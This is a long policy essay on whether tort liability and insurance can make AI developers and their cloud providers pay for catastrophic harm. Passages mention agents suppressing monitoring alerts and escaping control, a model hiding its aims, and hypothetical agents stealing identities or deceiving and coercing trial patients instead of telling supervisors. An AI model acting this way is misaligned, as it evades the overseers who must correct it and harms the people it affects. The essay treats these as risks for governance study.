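If a judgment threatened to shut down Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, hospitals, banks and government agencies could lose services they depend on. The government might lend the company money on easy terms, pay some of the victims itself or pass a law limiting the damages.

A company that expects to be rescued has less reason to be careful, a problem Trout calls "charity hazard." If the government covered half of the $1 trillion in the example above, the precaution would be worth only $5 billion to the lab and its provider. Victims might benefit from a rescue, but taxpayers would pay for it.

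A rescue is far from certain. Trout looked briefly at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, and the companies responsible seem to have received little public help beyond the emergency response. He also notes that an angry government might punish the AI industry instead of supporting it. The hyperscalers have a better chance of a rescue than most companies because so many others rely on them.

#### When market value is a better guide

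These problems are most serious when the judgment is large enough to destroy the company. A hyperscaler that survives can pay out of future profits. If it earned $100 billion a year for the decade after the disaster, it could in principle pay $1 trillion over that time, even if its net assets were only $400 billion. In an American bankruptcy, a court can also give victims shares in the reorganised company, so they benefit if it recovers.

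The $400 billion assumed for each hyperscaler could therefore be too low, or far too high if the disaster damaged the wider economy. A pandemic or a long power cut would reduce the provider's income while claims against it grew.

### Does adding suppliers multiply the money by less than ten?

Weil has argued that joint and several liability raises the largest compensable harm by less than a factor of ten. He was replying to a suggestion that programmers, operators and the AI company should share liability, and was not discussing hyperscalers in particular. Whether he is right about hyperscalers depends on how rich the developer is.

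Adding $400 billion each from Amazon and Google to Anthropic's $200 billion raises the amount available to pay for a catastrophe to $1 trillion, five times as much. Adding $400 billion from Microsoft to OpenAI's $100 billion also increases the total fivefold. Google has no outside provider to add for Gemini.

For poorer developers, he is far off. If Google were liable too, a $10 billion lab that rents its machines and Google could together pay for 41 times as much harm as the lab could alone. For the start-up with $5 million, the factor is about 80,000.

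But Weil was talking about the largest harm that anyone could pay for, and he is probably right about that. Google could already pay hundreds of billions of dollars for a disaster caused by Gemini. Even if a law made ten companies pay $400 billion each, the total would be $4 trillion, a quarter of the estimated cost of Covid-19 to the United States. Insurers couldn't make up the difference. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) says that traditional insurance cannot handle AI's extreme risks.

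Some harms are so large that adding defendants makes no difference. On the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil called such harms, which include human extinction, "practically non-compensable". Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, says they create an "extreme judgment-proof problem".

### Which disasters come within reach?

Upstream liability makes the most difference when a small company causes the harm. A start-up with $5 million can't pay for a $1 billion accident, while a hyperscaler could pay for a $100 billion one. If the hyperscaler were liable, victims could be compensated for accidents costing up to a few hundred billion dollars, instead of a few million. But providers know least about their small customers, so making them liable would compensate victims more reliably than it would prevent accidents.

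When a developer is as rich as Anthropic or OpenAI, suppliers matter mainly for disasters costing between about $100 billion and $1 trillion. Below that range, the developer could often pay on its own, although its other creditors might take much of the money. The upper end could reach $2 trillion if the suppliers stayed profitable and paid over many years, or fall well below $1 trillion if the disaster hit them too.

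No combination of companies could pay in full for damage above a few trillion dollars. Victims would still be better off with a rich defendant than a poor one. If a disaster killed a million people and their families collected the whole $1 trillion from a lab and its provider, each family would receive $1 million, compared with at most $10,000 from a $10 billion lab alone.

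## Would liability work if money were no limit?

If every AI developer and cloud provider could pay any damages a court ordered, victims of a $10 trillion pandemic could recover everything they were owed. The lab in the earlier example would also buy the $20 billion precaution, because the precaution would save it $100 billion in expected damages. But the threat of damages would still not help prevent human extinction, because nobody would be left to claim them. Even after smaller disasters, victims might be unable to prove who harmed them, or the culprit might be a government or company beyond the court's reach.

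### Extinction

The people who run AI companies have a reason to avoid extinction, since they would die too, but they may accept far more risk than the rest of the world would. An executive who hopes to become enormously rich might accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, but with AI that gamble would also endanger eight billion other people. Liability can't correct this, even if it extends to cloud providers.

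Liability for smaller accidents might still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly. Trout expects this to happen to the extent that the two kinds of risk are correlated. For example, a lab that improves its monitoring to stop agents from hacking other companies may also get better at catching an agent trying to escape human control.

But a filter that stops a chatbot from giving bad medical advice would do little about an escape. Weil (2024) accepts in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that the cheapest ways to prevent ordinary accidents may not reduce the largest risks as much, though he sees no strong reason to expect this. A liable cloud provider could strengthen the indirect effect by pushing its customers towards precautions that reduce both ordinary accidents and the largest risks.

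### Disasters without a warning

A near miss is a smaller accident that reveals the risk of a far larger one. Weil wants courts to award extra damages after near misses, so that companies pay for the larger risk while they still can. But in *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil acknowledges that this would not work for disasters that are unlikely to be preceded by near misses.

This is mainly a problem for existential harm. If a company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, the prospect of having to do so would give it a reason to be careful even if no smaller accident came first. Under a negligence rule, though, the company might struggle to predict what precautions a court would expect, because there would be no earlier cases to learn from.

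A model that hid its aims until it could do enormous damage would give no warning. So far there have been many warnings, including the Hugging Face break-in and the other incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents. But many of those incidents may not have injured anyone outside the company, in which case nobody could have sued for damages. Warnings may also become harder to notice. Boone reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI has found that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

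A cloud provider might notice an escaped agent that its customer had missed, but it would have a reason to keep quiet if it had to share the damages. A legal duty to report incidents would work better, because the provider could face a penalty for staying silent.

### Proving who caused the harm

Even victims who know that AI harmed them may be unable to prove it, because the developer will probably hold most of the evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that labs disclose too little about their testing and management for outsiders to check their safety claims or establish liability. It recommends that labs keep detailed safety records, which could also help careful developers defend themselves.

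Victims may also struggle to find expert witnesses. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that former lab employees founded many of the leading independent testing organisations and make up much of their staff. These former employees may still own shares in the labs, and they depend on the labs for access to models.

Negligence claims also require the victim to prove that the lab's carelessness caused the injury. If a lab skips a safety test and its model later gives someone dangerous advice, the victim must show that the test would have prevented the injury, for example because the lab would have delayed the release after seeing the results. Weil considers this requirement a strong reason to prefer strict liability, because it can be very hard to trace a model's behaviour to a missing test.

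Ramakrishnan replies that American courts often relax the rules when victims face this kind of difficulty. In 1962, a federal appeals court ordered a shipping company to pay full damages for a sailor who fell overboard, because the captain had not tried to rescue him. The crew had last seen the sailor more than five hours before they noticed he was missing, so nobody could show that a rescue attempt would have saved him. In 1998, another appeals court ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and such an accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

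Courts have also helped victims who could not identify the company that harmed them. In lawsuits over DES, a drug doctors once gave to pregnant women, some courts let victims recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. Victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack might ask for the same treatment, but their case would be weaker because the DES makers sold essentially the same drug, while one lab's model may be much better at hacking than another's.

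This leniency would probably help victims less in claims against suppliers. Ramakrishnan explains that judges are more willing to relax the rules on causation when they have strong evidence of carelessness, and a company that only rented out machines may not have been careless. He also speculates that judges might become stricter about causation under strict liability, where victims would not have to prove carelessness.

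The need to prove causation can even encourage developers to take more risk. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs that victims may later use as evidence. If it publishes the model's weights instead, victims will find it harder to show which model a hacker used. If the hacker rented machines from a cloud provider, the provider's records might supply some of the missing evidence. But a provider that could be held liable has a reason to keep as few records as possible, so victims might benefit more from having it testify than from suing it.

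### When there was no precaution to take

A lab may follow every known safety practice and still cause a disaster. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil compares this to a driver hitting a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but generally not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a smaller car would have been safer. Weil expects courts to treat AI similarly, asking whether the lab used established safety methods but not whether it should have built the model at all.

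Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates negligence law. He cites a 1951 case in which a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground. One judge wrote that if people could not play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Pennsylvania's highest court has likewise held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. He thinks a developer that made that argument would risk punitive damages.

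Weil still sees a gap in the law for harm that nobody involved could have foreseen. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides the theft. Under current Rhode Island law, the victims would have to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. A bill that Weil helped design would make the developer pay if the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. The bill does not extend this liability to the developer's suppliers. That is reasonable if the developer can pay, since a cloud provider is even less likely than the developer to know what precaution was missing.

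### Harm that is too remote for a lawsuit

Courts do not hold companies liable for every distant consequence of their actions. Weil gives the example of Meta publishing the weights of a model called Llama 4. If terrorists used a modified version to build a biological weapon, a court could plausibly hold Meta liable. But if Chinese labs learned from the model and OpenAI released something dangerous in a hurry to stay ahead of them, victims could sue OpenAI but would have no realistic claim against Meta for speeding up the race.

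Political harms raise the same problem. If AI-written propaganda changes the result of an election, millions of people may be worse off even though no one has suffered an injury a court could measure. Some rules could address these harms directly, for example by restricting the release of certain models' weights.

A supplier shared by several labs could help a little to reduce racing between them. Suppose the law made one cloud provider pay part of the damages for accidents at two rival labs. If a release by one lab pushed the other into cutting its safety tests, the provider would expect to pay more in damages, so it would have a reason to discourage the race. Neither lab has the same reason, because neither pays for the other's accidents. But the provider would also earn more from a race as both labs bought more computing, and competition law might limit how far it could coordinate them.

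### Who would pay for safety research?

A lab that discovers a better way to make AI safe may struggle to keep the method secret, and rivals can use it without stopping the lab from using it too. Economists call such things public goods, and companies usually produce too little of them.

For example, suppose a new safety technique would cost $2 billion to discover and would reduce expected damages by $1 billion at each of five labs. The technique is worth $5 billion in total, but no lab would pay for it alone, even under full liability, because each would save only $1 billion.

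The labs could share the cost, although each would be tempted to let the others pay. A provider that served all five and had to bear half of their damages would save $2.5 billion, so it could profitably fund the research itself. In practice, the labs use several providers, and those providers might also wait for one another to pay. A few large cloud companies could probably still reach an agreement more easily than all the labs that would benefit.

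Liability can still help here. Weil argues that strict liability rewards a lab for finding new precautions, whereas under a negligence rule, a lab can usually stop once it has adopted the established ones. But the lab gains only its own share of the benefit from new precautions. Weil therefore wants prizes, government subsidies and philanthropy to support safety research as well.

### Governments and foreign companies

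Many governments cannot be sued without their consent. Even if they consented, Weil doubts that damages would change their behaviour much, because taxpayers would pay and officials respond more to political pressure than to financial loss. Liability would therefore become much weaker if a government took over the leading labs. Officials could also misuse a model that a private company had built. Weil points out that most kinds of regulation would have trouble with nationalised labs too.

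Victims might still be able to sue a private cloud company even if its customer were a government agency, but the company would have little power over an agency that could invoke national security. Governments can also promise to protect their contractors against liability, as the United States does for those that run its nuclear sites.

A court can order a foreign developer to pay, but the victims may be unable to collect if the developer has no property in their country and its home courts refuse to enforce the judgment. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) notes that countries also differ in which law they apply, how much compensation victims receive and how well their courts work. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives false health advice, the local company may clearly be responsible, while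 the American developer's liability remains unsettled.

Upstream liability helps more with this problem than with most of the others. If a foreign lab rents machines from Amazon, victims in the United States could collect from Amazon without finding the lab's assets abroad. Amazon could also demand a deposit before renting out its machines. Upstream liability would work less well if the lab moved to a foreign cloud with no American assets, which strict rules might encourage. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries would enforce one another's judgments, but he acknowledges that the United States and China may not agree to one.

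### Would managers take the threat seriously?

A lawsuit may take years or decades, and the managers who took the risk may have left by the time it ends. If a company discounts future costs at 10% a year, a $100 billion judgment ten years away counts as about $39 billion today, unless the court adds interest.

Managers may also ignore the risk altogether. AI policy writer Dean Ball argues in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (Hyperdimensional) that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because the costs are so extreme that managers tend to set them aside instead of investing in precautions. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) warns that some companies may discount catastrophic risks entirely, even if they could be held liable.

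But lawsuits can also damage a company's reputation, and Ramakrishnan cites research that found this risk deterred companies more than financial penalties did. Lawsuits can expose internal emails and safety disputes long before a judge awards damages.

It is hard to say whether suppliers would take the threat of liability more seriously than AI labs would. A cloud provider may think it is even less likely than a lab to have to pay for a disaster the lab causes. But the Midwestern banks that avoided polluting businesses after a few court rulings show that upstream companies can react strongly to uncertain liability. A provider with thousands of other customers may also be less attached to a risky project than the lab whose future depends on it, unless the provider has invested billions in the lab.

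### Should liability be the centrepiece of AI policy?

Van der Merwe and colleagues argued in a 2024 article that tort law should play an "important, albeit subsidiary" role. One of their main reasons was that the most overconfident companies may move fastest, whatever damages they might owe. A regulator can require the same precautions from every company.

They also argued that courts may develop the law too slowly. Judges can rule only on the cases that reach them, and most viable claims settle first, as Garcia's did.

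Weil replied that tort should be the "centerpiece" because the main problem is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for those risks. He contrasts AI with climate change, where a tax works better than lawsuits because governments can measure a power station's carbon emissions but nobody can trace a particular flood to them. With AI, he expects that tracing a particular harm to a system will be easier than measuring in advance how much risk each lab creates.

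Weil also argues that estimating risk is difficult for regulators too. A regulator has to decide before an accident which precautions are worth their cost, while a jury can look at how a system failed. Legislators often disagree about how dangerous AI is, which makes it hard to agree on safety rules. Under strict liability, they would not need to settle that question first, because companies that caused more harm would pay more. Because courts are slow, he wants legislatures to set the liability rules in advance.

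Weil's reason for disagreeing with van der Merwe and colleagues is clearest when he compares AI with nuclear power. They had mentioned the Price-Anderson Act, which limits nuclear operators' liability, as an example of liability legislation. Weil thinks such a limit does less damage in nuclear power because regulators know how to make plants safe, whereas nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He concludes that AI developers should bear the risk, because regulators cannot write rules that would guarantee safety, short of a global ban on models above a certain level of capability.

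Ramakrishnan draws the opposite conclusion from the same lack of knowledge. In September 2024, he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature and that the United States should build on tort law. By 2026, he considered regulation "urgently required" because dangerous capabilities were emerging. Under the oversight he proposes, regulators would only have to check that developers are investigating their risks, which does not require knowing how to build a safe model.

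This avoids much of Weil's objection to regulation. It also addresses a weakness in Weil's proposal, which is that liability can discourage developers from looking for risks. Strict liability only partly solves that problem, because evidence of carelessness could still lead to punitive damages, and evidence that the model caused harm would become even more useful to victims.

Ball is less enthusiastic about tort law in general. For most harms, he would prefer that developers and their business customers agree by contract who pays. AI systems could negotiate the terms, so a florist might get more generous protection than a hospital, where mistakes are more dangerous. In return, developers would be shielded from tort claims. Customers would know in advance what they could recover, instead of depending on an unpredictable lawsuit. He points out that cloud companies already promise to cover some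 losses from low-risk uses of their services.

Contracts work less well for strangers, who have no chance to negotiate. Ball suggests that the contracts could include compensation for them, but a developer and its customer have little reason to be generous to people outside the contract. Legislators would have to set minimum terms. Ball also says his system would probably not be enough for catastrophes. For those, he suggests technical standards that would protect compliant companies from liability, or a collective insurance scheme like the nuclear industry's.

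None of these writers thinks that ordinary damages could deter companies from risking extinction. They disagree more about other disasters. For a very large disaster that leaves the courts working, Weil's case for liability becomes much stronger if companies can pay, because they would then have a reason to look for precautions that no regulator had thought of. Van der Merwe and colleagues would still worry about overconfident developers, and Ball about managers who ignore the risk.

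Weil's approach to existential harm depends on courts learning about near misses, which developers have reasons to hide. Someone would have to make developers look for these incidents and report them, so his version of liability needs some of the regulation that Ramakrishnan wants.

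## Can insurers cover and police catastrophic AI risk?

Managers may ignore a lawsuit that could come ten years from now, but they have to pay this year's insurance premium. An insurer that might have to pay for an AI disaster has reason to charge careless developers more, inspect their work and refuse to cover the worst of them. It could do much of what supporters of upstream liability expect of cloud providers. But it must be able to judge the risk and pay claims without going bankrupt, and many insurers are now trying to avoid covering AI losses at all.

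### How a premium can change behaviour

Suppose a lab buys $2 billion of liability cover for one year and has a 2% chance in that year of causing a disaster that would use up the whole policy. The insurer expects to pay $40 million, so it must charge at least that much. If the lab takes a precaution that halves the risk, the insurer can cut the premium by $20 million. The lab saves this money even if no accident happens.

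The premium reflects only what the insurer would pay. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, halving the risk is worth $1 billion to society but only $20 million to the insurer. A lab would not take the $300 million precaution from the earlier example to get a $20 million discount. The insurer could instead refuse to cover the lab without the precaution. This would work if the law required labs to carry insurance and no rival insurer offered more lenient terms.

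Insurance can also make a lab less careful, because someone else will pay for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect. An insurer can make customers pay the first part of any loss, inspect their work, or refuse their claims if they broke the policy's conditions. Some insurers also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws, as American car insurers did for airbags.

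Insurers have shaped safety rules before. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it still drafts model codes that state and local governments usually adopt, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the think tank CSIS. The paper supports having licensed private auditors do similar work for AI. The nonprofit Fathom developed this proposal and paid for the research.

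### Nine tests of an insurable risk

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. In October 2025, the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied them to generative AI.

| Criterion | What insurers want | The difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Without systematic testing, nobody can tell whether failures are random |
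| Maximum possible loss | A worst case the insurer can survive | One failure can disrupt many companies at once |
| Average loss | Moderate claims | Fines, lawsuits and lost reputation can be very costly |
| Loss frequency | Enough past losses to estimate the odds | There is little history, and uses vary widely |
| Information asymmetry | To know about as much as the customer | Insurers cannot easily check how a customer manages its AI |
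| Premiums | A price that covers losses but is affordable | Uncertainty raises prices, especially for small firms |
| Coverage limits | Limits high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to promise large sums |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Some AI output is harmful or biased |
| Legality | Clear rules on what they are insuring | Copyright, liability and AI laws are changing |

The Geneva Association's summary of the report names maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the most serious problems. CSIS's paper gives two different counts. In one place it says that generative AI fails three of the nine criteria and is under strain on five, leaving one that it passes. In another it says that AI fails three and is at risk on the other six, and it lists loss frequency instead of average loss among the failures. The association's summary supports the first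 list of failures. The association calls its own ratings subjective, so the exact count matters less.

The average loss is hard to estimate because AI losses vary so much. CSIS contrasts an Air Canada chatbot's mistake, which cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An insurer with only a few such cases can do little more than guess what the next one will cost.

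Information asymmetry creates two problems. Customers may become careless in ways the insurer cannot see, and the riskiest customers may be the most eager to buy (adverse selection). The Geneva Association found signs of adverse selection when it surveyed 600 business insurance customers in six countries, as companies that had suffered severe AI failures showed more demand for insurance than others. The association suggests that insurers could address both problems by requiring audits, certification by outside experts and incident reports.

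These ratings mainly concern ordinary companies that use AI. A catastrophe caused by a frontier developer would be harder to insure because the worst case is larger and there are no past disasters to learn from. But it might be easier in one way, because there are so few frontier developers that an insurer could study each of them closely, which it could never do for thousands of businesses that use chatbots.

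### What insurers cover now

Most existing business insurance policies don't mention AI, so insurers may have to pay for AI losses they didn't factor into premiums. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) reports an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may come from such policies. The estimate is from a study led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and so benefits if businesses worry about gaps in their cover.

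Insurers are now seeking to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. In April 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that state insurance regulators had approved more than 80% of requests for these exclusions. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups have filed for them. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleged that AI was involved. Insurers may not apply the exclusions that regulators approve, however. AIG, for example, obtained permission but said it had no current plans to apply its exclusion.

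Specialist insurers have begun to sell cover designed for AI, but only in small amounts. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. If the start-up with $5 million bought $50 million of cover, its victims could collect up to $55 million instead of $5 million, but that is only 5.5% of a $1 billion loss.

OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which would pay for at most 0.3% of the damage from a $100 billion accident. For the richest developers, insurance on this scale adds almost nothing to what victims could collect. Its main value would be that an insurer with money at stake checks the developer's work, but an insurer that risks only $300 million has limited reason to check thoroughly.

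Even these sums may not be available after the worst disasters. Trout is almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects that a few would sell AI catastrophe cover of a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of about 6–10% of the maximum payout, compared with typically 0.05–0.5% for ordinary cyber insurance. He thinks developers probably couldn't buy cover for much more than $500 million.

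A large developer can also insure itself through a captive, a subsidiary that covers only its parent. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored this. A captive may set some money aside for claims, but it doesn't bring in an outsider with a reason to question the developer's decisions.

Leading insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insuring AI are exaggerated. According to CSIS, they argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a dedicated market will develop, as it did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about ordinary losses, such as those from a chatbot's bad advice. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the AIUC-led study, says cover in the billions of dollars is achievable by 2030 if the industry works together. But it says catastrophes will need purpose-built arrangements, possibly including government backstops.

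### When thousands of customers claim at once

An insurer can usually pay for accidents because they don't all happen together. Suppose it covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, it will receive about 70 to 130 claims in almost every year. An annual premium of $15,000 per business would bring in $150 million, enough to pay even 130 claims.

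Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model, and the only danger is a 1% chance each year that a flaw in the model hits all of them. The insurer still expects to pay an average of $100 million a year, but it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owe $10 billion in the other. Its $150 million of premiums would cover 1.5% of that loss.

Insurers call this accumulation risk. More customers make an insurer's total losses more predictable relative to their size if the losses are independent, but if one flaw can hit everyone, each new customer makes the worst year worse. In the example, moving from independent losses to a shared flaw raises the standard deviation of the insurer's yearly payments, a measure of how much they vary, from about $10 million to about $1 billion.

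Real risks fall between these extremes. Businesses use the same model in different ways, so a flaw that ruins a hospital's diagnoses might not affect a law firm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Trout cites estimates that it cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and notes that early reports showed no large rise in premiums afterwards. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, but cyber insurers as a group stayed profitable that year. These cases show that insurers can survive some shared failures, though policy limits and exclusions protected them from larger losses.

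### The cloud provider as a single point of failure

Hyperscalers are attractive defendants partly because so many companies depend on them and have made them rich. That dependence also makes them risky for insurers. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that an attack on Amazon Web Services could damage organisations in every country and industry, so insurers cannot protect themselves by spreading their business across countries and industries. The insurance broker Lockton also treats shared AI infrastructure as a possible source of systemic losses.

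Suppose the 10,000 businesses in the example all run their AI on one cloud, and a security failure there causes each of them to lose $1 million. Their insurers would owe $10 billion. An insurer that pays a claim can normally take over the business's right to sue whoever caused the loss, but it is bound by the business's contract with the cloud provider. If that contract caps the provider's liability at a year's fees, the insurers might recover very little.

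Making the provider liable for more of the loss would move much of the cost from these insurers to the provider. That could be an improvement, because the provider controls the security of its data centres and can pay for large losses itself. It would also replace thousands of small, hidden exposures with one that everybody can see. Trout says that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above about $100 million, so the provider's insurer would probably watch the provider much more closely than the 10,000 businesses' insurers could.

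But a rule that made the provider pay for disasters caused by its customers would give its insurer a new accumulation problem. The provider might host a hundred companies running copies of the same open model. If that model had a dangerous flaw, all of them could cause harm in the same week, and the provider would face every claim. The insurer would have to cap its total payout for the whole group, however many victims there were.

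A single disaster could also leave an insurer facing claims from both the provider and its customers. If claims against the provider forced it to shut down part of its cloud, its other customers would lose business and claim on their own policies, possibly with the same insurer. Upstream liability therefore cannot rely on the provider to buy enough insurance for what the developer cannot pay. The provider would have to pay much of the cost itself.

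### What happened with cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would make AI much safer, because insurers have had more than two decades to improve cybersecurity and have largely failed.

Their first explanation is a shortage of data. Companies did not have to report most attacks and usually kept quiet to protect their reputations. State laws did require them to report breaches of personal data, so most early cyber policies covered little else. Insurers eventually collected years of claims data, but then attackers changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020, an unexpected surge of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums.

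AI incidents may be even harder to count. If a criminal uses a model to find a software flaw and write an attack, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do better with accidents that are frequent and hard to hide, such as driverless car crashes.

Cyber insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, which could show that a company used encryption but often didn't show whether the encryption was set up properly. More thorough inspections might have driven customers to rivals. Insurers therefore based most premiums on revenue or industry, which gave companies little financial reason to improve their security.

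Insurers also didn't know which safeguards worked best. Their claims records often didn't show what protection a customer had when it was attacked. One reason is that the lawyers insurers provided after an attack sometimes didn't want investigators to write such details down, in case a plaintiff obtained them. Leaving them out protected the customer and its insurer in court but made later attacks harder to prevent.

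Schwarcz and Wolff fear the same result with AI, where greater liability could lead insurers to send lawyers and demand symbolic safeguards that help developers win lawsuits without making their models safer. CSIS argues instead that cyber insurers failed because they lacked shared incident data and a reliable way to inspect customers, and that governments could help build both for AI.

### When insurers do reduce harm

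Trout accepts that insurers often fail in this way, but argues that their success depends on what they insure and how the market works. He works for AIUC, though the company did not fund his study. He finds that insurers do most to prevent accidents under these conditions:

- The possible losses are large and concentrated in a few policies. An insurer can learn from experience about small claims, but one catastrophe could ruin it, so it has to study the risk in advance.
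- The insurer specialises in one industry or is a mutual, which means that its customers own it.
- It faces little competition. Otherwise, a rival that spent nothing on safety research could use the results and charge less.
- Liability is clear and strict, so that preventing accidents saves more money than hiring lawyers.

Evidence from pollution insurance fits the first condition. Studies found that insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made firms less careful or helped only slightly, but that insurance against more serious risks, such as oil spills and leaking underground tanks, reduced harm.

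Nuclear insurers met most of these conditions, and they judged the risk surprisingly well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The leading government-commissioned study at the time estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. They had very few accidents to learn from, so insurers can sometimes make useful estimates with little data.

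Insurers have done much worse with dangers they had not thought of. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. During the Covid-19 pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had planned for epidemics, but business-interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns. AI insurers might likewise prepare for an AI-assisted cyberattack but be surprised by a kind of failure nobody had described.

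Trout also reads the history of cyber insurance more favourably. He agrees that insurers struggled to price each customer's risk, but their premiums generally covered total losses. A crude premium can still affect how much of a risky activity a company does. If an insurer charged by the size of a developer's operations, the developer would have a reason to release fewer models or release them more slowly, even if the premium didn't depend on its safety testing. Cloud providers could help insurers set such premiums, because their billing records show how much computing a developer uses.

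### Could frontier AI meet these conditions?

Trout thinks insurers could cover and police catastrophic AI risk, but only if the law forces developers to buy the right kind of insurance. He would require a few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including biological weapons attacks and failures of critical infrastructure. Insurers could not exclude these events, and developers could not use captives, which are in-house insurers. Since ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell so much cover, he wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer they would own jointly. If they did not, the government could make insurers set up a joint pool.

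A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, who know far more about AI than any insurer. As in the nuclear industry, each member would also have a reason to police the others. Trout contrasts this with a law that would make many AI companies buy about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, which would create a market much more like cyber insurance. Insurers would compete for customers, exclude catastrophes if they could, and learn about other risks only as claims came in.

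Trout's plan answers several of Schwarcz and Wolff's objections. An insurer with half a dozen customers would not need to rely on questionnaires, and customers could not leave for a more lenient rival. But data would still be scarce, and it would still be unclear which safeguards work. Trout replies that a government regulator would face the same difficulties. That is true, but it doesn't show that an insurer would overcome them.

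A mutual of AI developers would also have weaknesses that nuclear insurers did not have. Trout argues that AI founders tend to be overconfident, and they might bring that overconfidence to a mutual they owned. The mutual would also have few members to share losses. If six developers each had $2 billion of cover and a common flaw caused a disaster at all of them, the mutual would owe $12 billion.

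The insurer would lose the same $2 billion whether a disaster caused $10 billion or $10 trillion in damage, just as a developer bankrupted by either disaster would lose the same amount. It would therefore have little financial reason to demand precautions that reduce the damage without preventing the disaster, though its inspections might still prevent some of the largest disasters.

### What would settle the disagreement?

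Researchers could test how well insurers police AI risk by checking whether they charge a developer less after it improves its safety, or base the price on revenue as cyber insurers mostly did. AIUC already requires customers to meet its safety standard and undergo outside evaluations every quarter. Researchers could compare its customers with similar companies whose insurers only send a questionnaire. They would need to know how safe each company was before it bought insurance, since careful companies might be more willing to accept inspections.

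They would also need to count accidents separately from claims. If insured companies paid out less but had just as many accidents, that would support Schwarcz and Wolff's view that insurers mainly limit liability. If accidents fell as well, that would strengthen Trout's case. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and those reports could supply some of the figures.

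Catastrophes are too rare to count in this way, and there are too few frontier developers for a reliable statistical comparison. But researchers could check whether an insurer's ratings predict which developers will have near misses. American Nuclear Insurers adjusts each reactor's premium after its inspections, and its ratings correlate with the government regulator's findings and the industry's safety index. If an AI insurer's ratings predicted incidents no better than a developer's revenue did, its premiums would give developers little reason to become more careful.

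## Can liability be redesigned to reach catastrophic risk?

A developer can lose no more than it owns, and an insurer can lose no more than it has promised to pay, so neither has a financial reason to prevent harm beyond that point. Several writers have therefore looked for ways to charge companies for the largest risks in advance, while there is still someone to pay and a court to collect. The best-known proposal is Weil's plan to raise damages after near misses.

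### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse.

He gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives or coerces patients into taking part instead of telling its supervisors. Some of the patients fall ill and sue. The company was lucky to discover the system's faults this way, because it had released the system without knowing how much harm they could do.

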